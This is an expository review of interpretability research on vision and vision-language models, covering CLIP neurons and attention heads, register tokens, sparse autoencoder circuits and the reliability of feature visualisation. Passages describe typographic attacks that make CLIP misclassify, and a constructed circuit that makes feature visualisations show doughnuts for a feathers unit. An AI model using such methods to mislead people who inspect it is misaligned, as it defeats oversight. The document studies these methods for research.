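If CLIP turns a photograph into the vector (3, 4), the caption "a photo of a dog" into (4, 3) and "a photo of a car" into (5, 0), the photograph's cosine similarities to the two captions are 24/25 = 0.96 and 15/25 = 0.6, so CLIP labels it a dog. Training raises the similarity of matching images and captions and lowers that of mismatched ones. After training, a user can sort pictures into new categories by writing a caption for each category.

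Before Nanda wrote his list, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's image network that respond to one subject in several forms (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*). One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. By contrast, a neuron for human faces in InceptionV1 responded to photographs but hardly at all to drawings or words. Of the 50 neurons that Goh's team sampled from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network, 38 were interpretable and 9 were polysemantic, and the team could not interpret the other 3.

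To test one neuron more carefully, researchers sorted about 650 images by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations had to do with Donald Trump. But weaker activations are much more common and may mean something else, so a label that fits the strongest images can miss most of what a neuron does. For example, a neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium activations mostly reflected people's ethnicity.

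A catalogue of neurons also leaves out information that the network stores across many neurons. OpenAI noted that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron and could not explain the ability as a simple combination of concepts such as "California" and "city".

Because the same neurons respond to objects and to written words, text in a picture can make CLIP misclassify it. When Goh's team wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. They called this a typographic attack.

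OpenAI's team published a feature visualisation of every neuron in the CLIP model it studied most, an enlarged ResNet. For this model, researchers had already taken the first step that Nanda recommended for ResNets in problem 7.1. The team had trouble making feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models and couldn't explain why. Neither these visualisations nor Gorton and Lewis's later autoencoders for ResNet18 show how a ResNet computes its features, so they leave most of problem 7.1 open.

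### What the attention heads contribute

Other versions of CLIP use a vision transformer for images. It represents each patch of the picture as a list of numbers, called a token. An extra class token, which belongs to no patch, provides the final output. Attention heads move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers called MLPs process each token separately. Both add their results to the existing tokens rather than replacing them, so the output is a sum.

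Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this fact to divide an image's representation into parts. Leaving aside a normalisation step that they handled separately, it is

M_image(I) = P z_class + Σ_l P MSA_l + Σ_l P MLP_l

Here z_class is the class token at the start, MSA_l and MLP_l are what layer l's attention heads and MLP add to it, and the matrix P converts the result into the space that images share with captions. The attention part divides further, into one term for each patch i, layer l and head h:

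c_(i,l,h) = P α_(i,l,h) W_(l,h) z_(i,l−1)

The token z_(i,l−1) represents patch i at the input to layer l. The head multiplies it by a fixed matrix W and by an attention weight α, which depends on the image. Summing these terms over all patches gives a head's contribution, and summing them over all heads and layers gives a patch's contribution.

The researchers first looked for parts they could ignore. Replacing all the MLP terms with their averages over many images lowered one model's accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to every attention layer before the last four also made little difference, which left 64 attention heads to explain.

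Each head's contribution is in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so text can describe it. The team collected 3,498 descriptions and searched for the one whose direction captured the most variation in a head's output across images. They recorded that description, removed its direction from the head's outputs and the other descriptions, and repeated the search. This produced a list of descriptions for each head, and many of the lists had an obvious theme.

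| Layer and head | Theme | Some of its top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 21, 11 | Geography | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| 22, 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| 22, 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| 23, 10 | Number | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| 23, 12 | Texture | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |

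When the researchers reduced each head to 60 such directions and averaged out everything else, accuracy was still 72.77%, so the descriptions cover most of what matters for classification. But the themes depend partly on the pool of sentences, which ChatGPT wrote. The researchers asked it for more sentences about patterns they had already noticed, such as colours. A head that tracks something absent from the pool would appear to have no clear role, and some heads did appear to have none.

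The themes were useful for removing a misleading cue. In the Waterbirds data set, some photographs show water birds against a land background, or land birds against water, and models often classify the bird by its background. For a duck in a forest, a shape head might add 0.4 in favour of "waterbird" and a texture head 0.2, while a location head subtracts 0.9. The total is −0.3, so the model gives the wrong answer. If the location head's average contribution is zero, replacing its −0.9 with that average raises the total to 0.6, which gives the correct answer.

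Gandelsman's team did this for every head they had labelled as tracking location. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, tried this five times and kept the best result. The table gives accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

| Model | Unchanged | Random heads removed | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
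| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

For ViT-L, removing heads at random produced 10 of the 25 points of improvement, so the labels account for about 15. In the other two models, the labels account for 5 or 6 points. Still, choosing heads by their labels beat the best random choice in all three models.

Dividing the sum by patch provides another check. The team scored each patch's contribution against a caption such as "An image of a dog" and used the scores to separate the object from its background. This method classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method they tested, even though CLIP was not trained to locate objects.

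This is a good answer to problem 7.12, which was to apply transformer-circuit techniques to CLIP's attention heads. The formula comes directly from earlier work on language models. The method takes the attention weights as given, so it does not explain how a head selects the patches it draws on. It also ignores indirect effects, such as an early layer changing what a later head receives.

### What the neurons contribute

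The neurons in the MLPs barely affect the output directly, but they do affect what later attention heads pass on. Removing a neuron doesn't reliably show how much it matters, because others often compensate. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore calculated only the part of a neuron's effect that passes through later heads to the output:

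φ_n(I) = Σ (p_i α_(i,l,h)) (P W_(l,h) w_n)

The sum covers all patches and all later heads. The first bracket is neuron n's activation p_i at patch i multiplied by a later head's attention to that patch. The second bracket contains w_n, the fixed vector that the neuron adds to a token, and doesn't depend on the image. For each neuron, this effect was large in fewer than 2% of images, and it pointed in nearly the same direction each time. The network classified almost as well when the researchers replaced each neuron's effect with a single direction.

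A single direction can still combine unrelated things. The descriptions that best matched one neuron included stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. Gandelsman's team used such overlaps to automatically generate pictures that often fooled CLIP, because they contained concepts that shared neurons with the wrong answer.

Problem 7.13 was to refine the 2021 technique for generating text that activates a neuron. The later method serves much the same purpose but chooses from a fixed pool of descriptions, so it can't produce one outside that pool. Problem 7.10, on the weights between neurons in adjacent layers, fits the newer models less well because their neurons can influence others many layers later, and most of a neuron's effect on the output passes through attention. None of these studies measures how sparse the connections between adjacent layers are.

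Overlapping features may also explain why CLIP confuses which colour belongs to which object. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) gave CLIP a picture of a red square and a green circle with the caption "a green square". The image regions that most affected the match included both objects. Using 500 drawings of coloured shapes, they also found that when many units responded to both of two features, CLIP's outputs for those features were more similar and easier to confuse. But the correlation was weak. The units they measured were also the outputs of each MLP, which have no non-linear step of their own, so there is less reason to expect each unit to have a single meaning than there is for the neurons that Gandelsman's team studied.

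### Registers

A common way to explain a vision transformer's decision is to map how much attention the class token gives to each patch. In many models, these maps have bright spots in places that seem irrelevant, such as an empty sky. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) explained why this happens in DINOv2, a Meta model trained on unlabeled images.

About 2% of its patch tokens were roughly ten times as long as the rest, where length is the square root of the sum of the token's squared values. These long tokens were mostly in patches that looked like their neighbours. A simple classifier could identify a normal token's position in the picture 41.7% of the time, but a long token's only 22.8% of the time. Long tokens contained much more information about the picture as a whole. For example, a classifier given one normal token correctly named the type of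 aircraft in 17.1% of pictures, compared with 79.1% when given one long token.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was reusing uninformative patches as storage. They tested this by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belonged to no patch. The long patch tokens disappeared, and the attention maps became smoother. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. A program that finds objects from DINOv2's features correctly located 55.4% of them, up from 35.3%. The same program did slightly worse when registers were added to OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP.

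A later reproduction, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), confirmed much of this but narrowed some of the claims. Darcet and colleagues had found long tokens only in the three largest of six DINOv2 models. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small models of other kinds, so size isn't the only cause. They found bright spots in the attention maps of one DINOv2 model where the tokens had a normal length, so researchers can't assume that every bright spot is a storage token.

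In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long tokens to individual neurons. In one OpenCLIP model, the tokens first appeared after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at those positions. To test whether these neurons were responsible, the team copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set that neuron's activations to zero everywhere else. The long token then appeared at the chosen patch, and editing random neurons had little effect.

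They could also move the long tokens out of the image, without any retraining, by adding one blank token and directing the neurons' activations there. For DINOv2, this improved object-finding from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. The network does need the storage, though, since OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20% when the team silenced the neurons without providing another place for their activations.

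Moving a long token onto a patch erases most of the patch's own content, which gives a defence against typographic attacks. Jiang's team located the misleading text with a separate program and moved long tokens there, which reduced the attacks' success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the text in the picture reduced it to 7.6%, so the defence has little practical advantage over this, but the similar results are good evidence that the network stops using what was in those patches.

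Feature visualisation and searches for strongly activating photographs both assume that a neuron responds to something in the picture. The register neurons instead help the model store information, so a researcher using these methods on them might find only skies and blank walls. Language models similarly have tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. This similarity is one of the more useful findings for problem 7.2, which is about what ideas transfer between vision and language transformers.

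### From features to circuits

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives the broadest account of the features in these networks. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary image classifier) and labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 from each layer. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people outside the field found the features easier to interpret than neurons at every depth, though features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in early or late layers.

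Early features respond to colours, lines and corners, and later ones to parts of objects and whole objects, much as in InceptionV1. The second layer of the classifier contains curve detectors that together cover all angles. Some features also depend on how the image is cut into patches. One early feature responds to L-shaped corners only when the corner lies within a single patch. Others respond to a certain row, column or position, whatever the image shows there.

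The researchers then studied how features in one layer produce those in the next. A picture has hundreds of patches, so a circuit that followed every patch through every attention head would be too large to understand. They instead averaged each feature over all patches and connected features in adjacent layers directly, without describing the attention heads and MLPs in between. They call the result a residual replacement model.

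It estimates the importance of a connection from feature u to feature d in the next layer as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) (∂d/∂u) (u − u′)

where m is the network's score for a class and u′ is the feature's median activation over the data set. If u is 3 and its median is 1, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the class score by 2, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. The search begins with the most important features in the last layer, keeps the features in the previous layer that matter most to them, and continues back to the first.

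For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate the first six layers. A feature for round shapes appears next, followed by one for round fruit, and then one that responds only to Granny Smiths. The same method can trace an individual feature instead of a class. One curve detector depended on line detectors, which depended on features for colour contrast. Researchers had found the same sequence in InceptionV1, which has no attention heads. This similarity is some of the best evidence on whether understanding one architecture helps with the next, a question behind the first three image problems.

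To check the circuits, the researchers measured faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

If the class score is 10 for the whole network, 2 with no features and 9 with only the circuit's features, faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%. Average faithfulness across circuits of different sizes was 94.1% for the classifier, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Random sets of features scored about 30%, and circuits of neurons found by the same method scored 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4% on the three models, in that order.

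A circuit with high faithfulness preserves the model's answer, but the connections within it could still be wrong. When the researchers removed a circuit's features in one layer, its features in later layers weakened by about 54% on average, compared with 31–36% for random circuits. This shows that the connections are real, but much of the later features' activation comes from elsewhere.

The circuits can also reveal when a network relies on misleading cues. In the classifier, the feature for "freight car" depended partly on one for graffiti, because many freight cars in the training pictures had graffiti on them. The researchers removed one such misleading feature for each of seven classes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network's ability to tell pictures of the real object from pictures of the cue alone rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Another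 method, which searched all the training images, reached 0.917.

These results answer much of problem 7.2, since they show that autoencoders and circuit-finding work on vision transformers once researchers adapt them to images. Problem 7.11 was to explain a circuit in CLIP as rigorously as the curve circuit in InceptionV1 had been explained. Nobody has met that standard here, because a replacement model skips the attention heads and MLPs whose weights a researcher would need to write by hand. The register neurons may be the closest case, but Jiang's team did not explain how the network identifies the uninformative patches.

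None of these studies examines ConvNeXt, the subject of problem 7.3. The curve results suggest that ConvNeXt may also build curve detectors from lines, a prediction that could be tested.

### Are visual features directions?

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually assume that a network's features are nearly perpendicular directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this assumption describes DINOv2. The paper's autoencoder represents each token, a vector of 768 numbers, using at most about eight of its 32,000 features, and recovers more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

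Fel and colleagues first compared the features that matter for different tasks. Separating objects from their surroundings relies mostly on boundary features, and estimating depth relies on three families of visual cue. Some of the features important for classification, which they call "Elsewhere" concepts, are active everywhere except on the object. A map of where such a feature is active would highlight the background, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network was ignoring the object.

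The features only partly fitted the usual picture, in which they point in nearly perpendicular directions. Some came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, like the two ends of one scale. Many others pointed in more similar directions than expected, especially those used for the same task. The tokens from a single image also formed a smooth, connected set, even after the researchers removed position information.

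Fel and colleagues propose instead that a token is a sum of mixtures of typical examples, or archetypes. A patch of fur might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, mostly "brown" among colours and mostly "fluffy" among textures. Within each group, the weights are positive and add up to 1. If "rabbit" is at (4, 0) and "fox" at (0, 4), a mixture of three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter fox is at (3, 1). No mixture of the two can go further towards "rabbit" than (4, 0). If features are directions, (8, 0) should mean a very strong "rabbit", but if they are regions, it lies outside what the network normally produces. Steering a network by adding a large vector could then fail even when the vector points in the right direction.

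They base the proposal partly on how attention works, because each head outputs a weighted average and the network adds these averages together. However, the vectors a head averages change with every image, whereas archetypes would have to stay the same. The similarity between features is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Fel's team made the results reproducible by requiring every direction in the dictionary to be a mixture of real activations, which tend to resemble one another. The findings are good evidence that a list of independent directions leaves out some of the structure, as the possible ring of curve features in InceptionV1 also suggests, but they are much weaker evidence for archetypes in particular.

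### Image generators

A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by learning to remove noise. During training, a program takes a picture x₀, adds random noise ε, and gives the network the result:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t sets how much of the picture remains. If a_t is 0.64, a pixel of 0.8 and noise of −0.5 combine to give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. The network has to predict the noise from the noisy picture, usually with the help of a caption. If it correctly predicts −0.5, reversing the formula gives (0.34 + 0.3)/0.8 = 0.8, the original pixel. To generate a new picture, the program runs the same network at every step.

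The repeated steps in a diffusion model complicate interpretation, because a neuron's role may change as the picture becomes clearer. Feature visualisation (problem 7.16) normally needs only an image as input. For a diffusion model, a researcher would also have to choose a noise level and a caption, and the resulting visualisation could depend on both.

Problem 7.17 is to look for neurons that respond to an artist's style. OpenAI had already found art-style neurons in CLIP's image network. The original Stable Diffusion receives its captions through CLIP's text network, so a researcher would need to check whether a style neuron in the generator does more than pass on what CLIP already computed.

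A single activation patching experiment could address both this and problem 7.18, on whether different circuits are active at different noise levels. A researcher can easily produce a matched pair of runs by keeping the same starting noise and changing only the caption, for example from "a harbour" to "a harbour in the style of Thomas Kinkade". Copying activations from one run to the other, first at early steps and then at late ones, would show which parts of the network affect the style and when. Some newer generators, such as SDXL Turbo, can produce a picture in one step, which makes them simpler to study, but single-step results can't answer 7.18.

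The CVPR workshop papers on diffusion models show that the topic was not completely neglected, but they do not establish how far anyone has answered Nanda's three questions.

### Language models that take pictures

In a vision-language model, an image network like CLIP's turns a picture into tokens, and a language model processes them along with the user's words. Language models can use these tokens surprisingly easily. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that a transformer trained only on text contains neurons that respond to the content of pictures. Changing these neurons' activations can remove a concept from the model's caption.

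Reinforcement learning can make vision-language models much better at tasks they perform by looking at a screen. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, investigated which part of the model improves. They trained a model with about 3 billion parameters on four tasks, including Sokoban, where its success rate rose from 13% to 80%. The model also got better at answering simple questions about the pictures, such as how many boxes there were, while a copy trained on expert demonstrations did not.

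The researchers trained probes to read the answers from different parts of the model. In Sokoban, probe accuracy in the image network stayed between 21% and 24% throughout training, while in a middle layer of the language model it rose from 48% to 64%. The language model's later layers also gave slightly more attention to the picture. Increasing this attention in the untrained model, without changing any weights, recovered part of the improvement in answering questions.

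This supports the view that training mainly taught the model to make better use of what the image network already supplied. The title's claim that it did not learn "how to perceive" is harder to establish with probes. In FrozenLake, another of the tasks, a probe on the image network was right 66–69% of the time, while one on the language model's middle layer was right 81% of the time even before training. The language model gets the picture only through the image network, so the image network's output must contain information that the probe missed. Training could have improved some of that information without changing the probe's score.

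## Are image models and agents harder to interpret than language models?

Nanda expected agents to be harder to interpret than other networks, and he rated almost none of the image problems as easy. If he was right, difficulty may explain most of the shortage of follow-up work. Researchers who work with images give concrete reasons for the difficulty, starting with how hard it is to change only one thing in an image at a time.

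### Swapping a name and swapping a puppy

Activation patching is simple with a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the library, and Tom gave a book to", which a language model should continue with "Anna". The researcher changes only the word "Anna", to "Kate". If each name is a single token, the later words also keep their positions. The researcher then copies activations from the original sentence into the changed one at different layers and positions, in the kind of sweep that *PatchLens* describes. Any shift in the model's answer from "Kate" to "Anna" must come from the name.

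A photograph of a puppy lying on grass has no such replaceable part. A photograph of a goat on grass will also differ in lighting, pose and background, and the goat's head may fall in a different patch from the puppy's. Activations copied from one photograph to the other carry all these differences at once.

Researchers have often avoided the problem by adding random noise until the model fails, then restoring activations from the clean run. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, argue that noise and masking create unnatural pictures and therefore unreliable results. They instead used data sets to find pairs of pictures whose labels differ in one element, such as a puppy or a goat on grass, or a happy or an angry face. In BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, patching with these pairs showed effects in the early and middle layers, while using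 noise showed them only in the last. But the team trusts the matched pairs partly because middle layers also matter in language models, which would be a poor reason if networks process pictures differently.

The backgrounds in these pairs still vary. The team also used Stable Diffusion to repaint part of a photograph, for example so that a man sits on a chair instead of on sand. The results were similar, but the generator sometimes added faults such as extra fingers.

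In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman blames the lack of such methods for the small amount of work on models that combine pictures and text. Rudman helped invent one of these methods, so this is not a neutral opinion. But the timing fits, because that method appeared 18 months after Nanda began publishing the list.

Later researchers have made more closely matched pairs. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) uses pictures of yellow and blue bananas to test whether a model reports the colour in the picture or a banana's usual colour. Copying the activations of the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers in nine models. In the three scaled-up models, copying only the image tokens' activations had as much effect as copying those of all tokens.

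*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) compares edited text with edited pictures in three models that give verdicts on safety. Copying the last token's activations from one run to the other transfers the verdict from a certain layer onwards. That layer was 45, 19 and 26 in the three models when the text differed, and 44, 18 and 26 when the picture differed. Patching can evidently locate this layer about as precisely with well-matched pictures as with text. In early layers, however, copying only the edited region of the picture changed the verdict without fully reproducing the other run.

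The older difficulty remains. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, and it needed a separate adapter for each of four model families because they take in images differently.

### Patches, names and tasks

A language model has a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, which researchers can use as a list of names for what it computes. Joseph and Nanda point out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that image models have no equivalent. A yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The 1,000 ImageNet classes can serve as a makeshift vocabulary, but when Joseph used them to label the patches of one picture, some children were labelled "abaya", a kind of robe.

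Some features have no short name. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, human labellers found middle-layer features that responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points. Automatic labelling often relies on CLIP and a fixed list of concepts, so it would probably miss both.

The number of patches is a more practical obstacle. A common vision transformer cuts a picture into 196 patches, while circuit researchers usually give language models short prompts. Directly measuring how features in one layer affect 5,000 features in the next takes a separate calculation for each of the 5,000 at each patch, or 980,000 in total. The averaging in the residual replacement study reduces this to 5,000, which made the method about 200 times faster, but it no longer shows where in the picture each effect occurs. The gradients of vision transformers are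 also noisy, and correcting them made the circuits up to 1.6 times as faithful.

It is also harder to decide what to explain in an image model. Anyone can create a task for a language model by writing a prompt. If the prompt describes one person giving another a book, for example, the model's next word can show whether it tracks who received it. An image classifier only outputs which of its classes fits the picture, so someone who wants to study counting has to find a computation that may have no output of its own. Among other projects, Joseph and Nanda suggest building a set of simple visual problems, such as two apples plus two apples.

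These obstacles slow researchers down but don't stop them. Joseph and Nanda changed a vision transformer's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" by patching one attention head at one position. This single example shows that patching can work on an ordinary image classifier. Problem 7.15 is a similar question about InceptionV1.

### Can a picture explain a neuron?

Image researchers have feature visualisation, a tool that language researchers largely lack because nobody can adjust a word in tiny steps, as a computer adjusts pixels. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether researchers can trust the resulting pictures, first by building a network in which they are wrong. Their circuit amounts to

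A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

F is the activation of a unit for feathers, D is the activation of a unit for doughnuts, and k is a large constant. E is the output of a small classifier, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualisation. Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of feathers gives F = 8 and D = 0. Then A is 0 + 8 = 8, just as in the original network. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is 0 and A equals D. Feature visualisation therefore produces an image of a doughnut, even though the unit responds only to feathers when the input is a photograph.

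Adding such circuits throughout the last layer of InceptionV1 scrambled the visualisations but lowered the model's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another method, which needs no classifier, made the visualisations of all 512 units in a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical without changing the model's accuracy.

Ordinary networks contain no deliberate trick of this kind, so the team also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. For each class, they compared the activations caused by photographs with those caused by the visualisation. On their scale, 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, the visualisation for "cat" and a photograph of a cat produced activations about as different as photographs of a cat and a pizza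 would.

This is strong evidence against using visualisations alone to explain how the network reaches its answer, but much weaker evidence against the work on curve detectors. That is because the comparison covered only visualisations of last-layer units, and the Circuits researchers had also used photographs, drawn curves and the weights.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a general limit on predicting a unit's activation from the images that produce its extremes. Suppose the activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a researcher knows which images produce the two extremes. Guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. If the researcher knows nothing else about the network, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could have the same extremes and behave differently on all other images.

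The theorem concerns the worst case, so feature visualisation may be much more reliable for real units. The same reasoning applies to language models, since someone who labels a feature from the sentences that activate it most is also extrapolating from extremes. The unreliability of feature visualisation therefore removes an advantage that image researchers seemed to have, but it doesn't leave them worse off than language-model researchers.

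### Do larger and newer image models help?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people can understand single units. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The data set covers 767 units in nine models and has more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

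When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for each model. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. Neither a larger model nor a larger training set helped, and people did slightly worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than with InceptionV1. Over this range of sizes, the results don't support Nanda's impression that large image models are easier to interpret than small ones. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs for every model.

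The figure of 80% also comes from an easy test, in which the new images were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply when people were given photographs as examples, and nearly to chance when they were given visualisations. People understood what produced a unit's strongest responses, but not much about its ordinary behaviour.

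Single units are often polysemantic, so they may be the wrong thing to test. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features instead, and also found a flaw in the earlier test. When images from the middle of the activation range replaced the strongly activating examples, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could partly succeed by working out what the unit did not respond to. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting these baselines reverses the order, leaving 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer.

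Colin's team therefore asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new picture. Let r be the share of the picture's pixels with a lower activation than the clicked one, and r_m the same share for the picture's average activation. The score is

s = 0.5 · r / r_m, if r is below r_m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (r − r_m) / (1 − r_m), otherwise

If r_m is 0.6, a click at r = 0.9 scores 0.875. In other trials, people described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how closely their descriptions agreed. The researchers collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400, from 377 people. They compared two supervised models, which learned from labelled pictures, with four general-purpose foundation models, which learned from captions or unlabelled pictures. The table gives the click scores multiplied by 100.

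| Model | Type | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so a feature can evidently seem clear to someone who has misunderstood it.

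The best predictor of a model's score was how tightly its features' activations concentrate in one part of a picture, with a correlation of 0.91 for clicks. The scoring formula doesn't seem to explain this, since if anything it lowers the scores of concentrated features. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5 · r_m, which is 0.45 when r_m is 0.6 and lower for concentrated features, whose r_m is usually higher.

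Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but they compared only six models and could easily have missed a real trade-off. With so few models, a correlation is statistically significant only if its magnitude exceeds about 0.8. They dismiss a correlation of −0.77 between how well models divide pictures into regions and how plausible people's descriptions are. The comparison may also favour supervised models, because they chose features that mattered for sorting pictures into ImageNet classes, and features learned from human labels are more likely to match human categories.

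### Typical pictures instead of extreme ones

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to improve the images people use to interpret a model's features. The photographs in a data set that activate a feature most strongly may be few and unrepresentative, and if a researcher shows every photograph above a threshold, many will only just pass it. Feature visualisation, by contrast, produces pictures that activate the feature strongly but look unlike anything real.

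Their alternative is to ask how natural pictures would change if the feature were active more often. Let p(x) be the probability of a natural picture x, and s(x) the feature's activation for it. Among all the distributions q whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they take the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over pictures from q. The solution is

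q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where β sets the strength of the effect and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of pictures have an activation of 0, 9% have 1 and 1% have 3. With β at 1, the shares become 67%, 18% and 15%. With β at 2, they become 16%, 12% and 72%. Strong examples gradually become more common, without a cut-off, and among pictures with the same activation the natural proportions stay the same.

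To sample pictures from q, the method uses a diffusion model as a stand-in for p. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished picture and shifts the noisy one slightly in the direction that would raise the feature's activation. The test covered 100 features from a convolutional version of DINOv3. Four people and two AI models rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared idea. The people gave this method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for a recent kind of feature visualisation and 1.95 for a method that searches for text prompts.

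The improvement is large, but the ratings measure whether pictures seem to share a meaning, and the DINOv2 result shows how misleading that impression can be. The published ratings also omit ordinary photographs, which outperformed feature visualisations in Zimmermann's study. A better test would be to show people the new pictures and ask them to click where the feature will be active in a photograph. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow and that a preference for natural-looking pictures may hide unnatural patterns that the network relies on. But varying β produces examples at several levels of activation, which partly answers Geirhos's objection to relying on extremes.

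### What is different about agents

The difficulties Nanda listed for agents have more to do with training and time. A classifier learns from a fixed set of photographs, so a researcher can show the same ones to every copy saved during training and attribute any change in activations to the weights. An agent's data depend on its behaviour. If a coin feature becomes active ten times as often during training, the network may have got better at detecting coins, or the agent may be reaching more of them. Testing every copy on the same stored positions separates these explanations, but an early copy may never have encountered positions that the finished agent reaches often.

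Many agents also have a value function that shares layers with the policy. A feature in those layers may help the network predict reward without affecting any move, so a researcher has to measure both outputs before deciding what the feature does. Nanda was particularly interested in how the policy and value function interact during training.

Interventions are harder to judge when behaviour unfolds over time, because each move changes what the agent sees next. If an edit had an independent 5% chance of altering each move, a 50-move route would stay the same only 0.95⁵⁰ of the time, or about 8%. An effect that looks small on single moves can therefore change the whole route. An edit can also change a move noticeably but have little effect on the overall route, as when an agent takes a wrong turn and then finds its way back.

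Small games also remove most of the difficulties that photographs cause. A 5 × 5 grid with one agent and one goal has 25 × 24 = 600 positions. A researcher can list them all, calculate the shortest route from each, and move the goal one square without changing anything else, so comparing positions doesn't require noise or an image generator. *200 COP in MI* advises starting with discrete states partly because they allow such comparisons. Researchers traced much of the Sokoban network's planning to particular weights, which is good evidence that agents are not inherently hard to interpret.

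Nanda warned, however, that a game can be too simple. If the diversity hypothesis is right, repetitive levels produce less interpretable features. The most promising games are varied enough to require a general method but small enough for a researcher to know the right answer.

### Does language only look easier?

A commenter on Joseph and Nanda's post observed that some image models also have exactly known correct outputs. An autoencoder should reproduce the picture it receives, so the correct value of every pixel is known, whereas nobody knows exactly what probability a language model should give each possible next word. The commenter added that image generators such as Stable Diffusion are very small compared with language models that do similarly impressive things.

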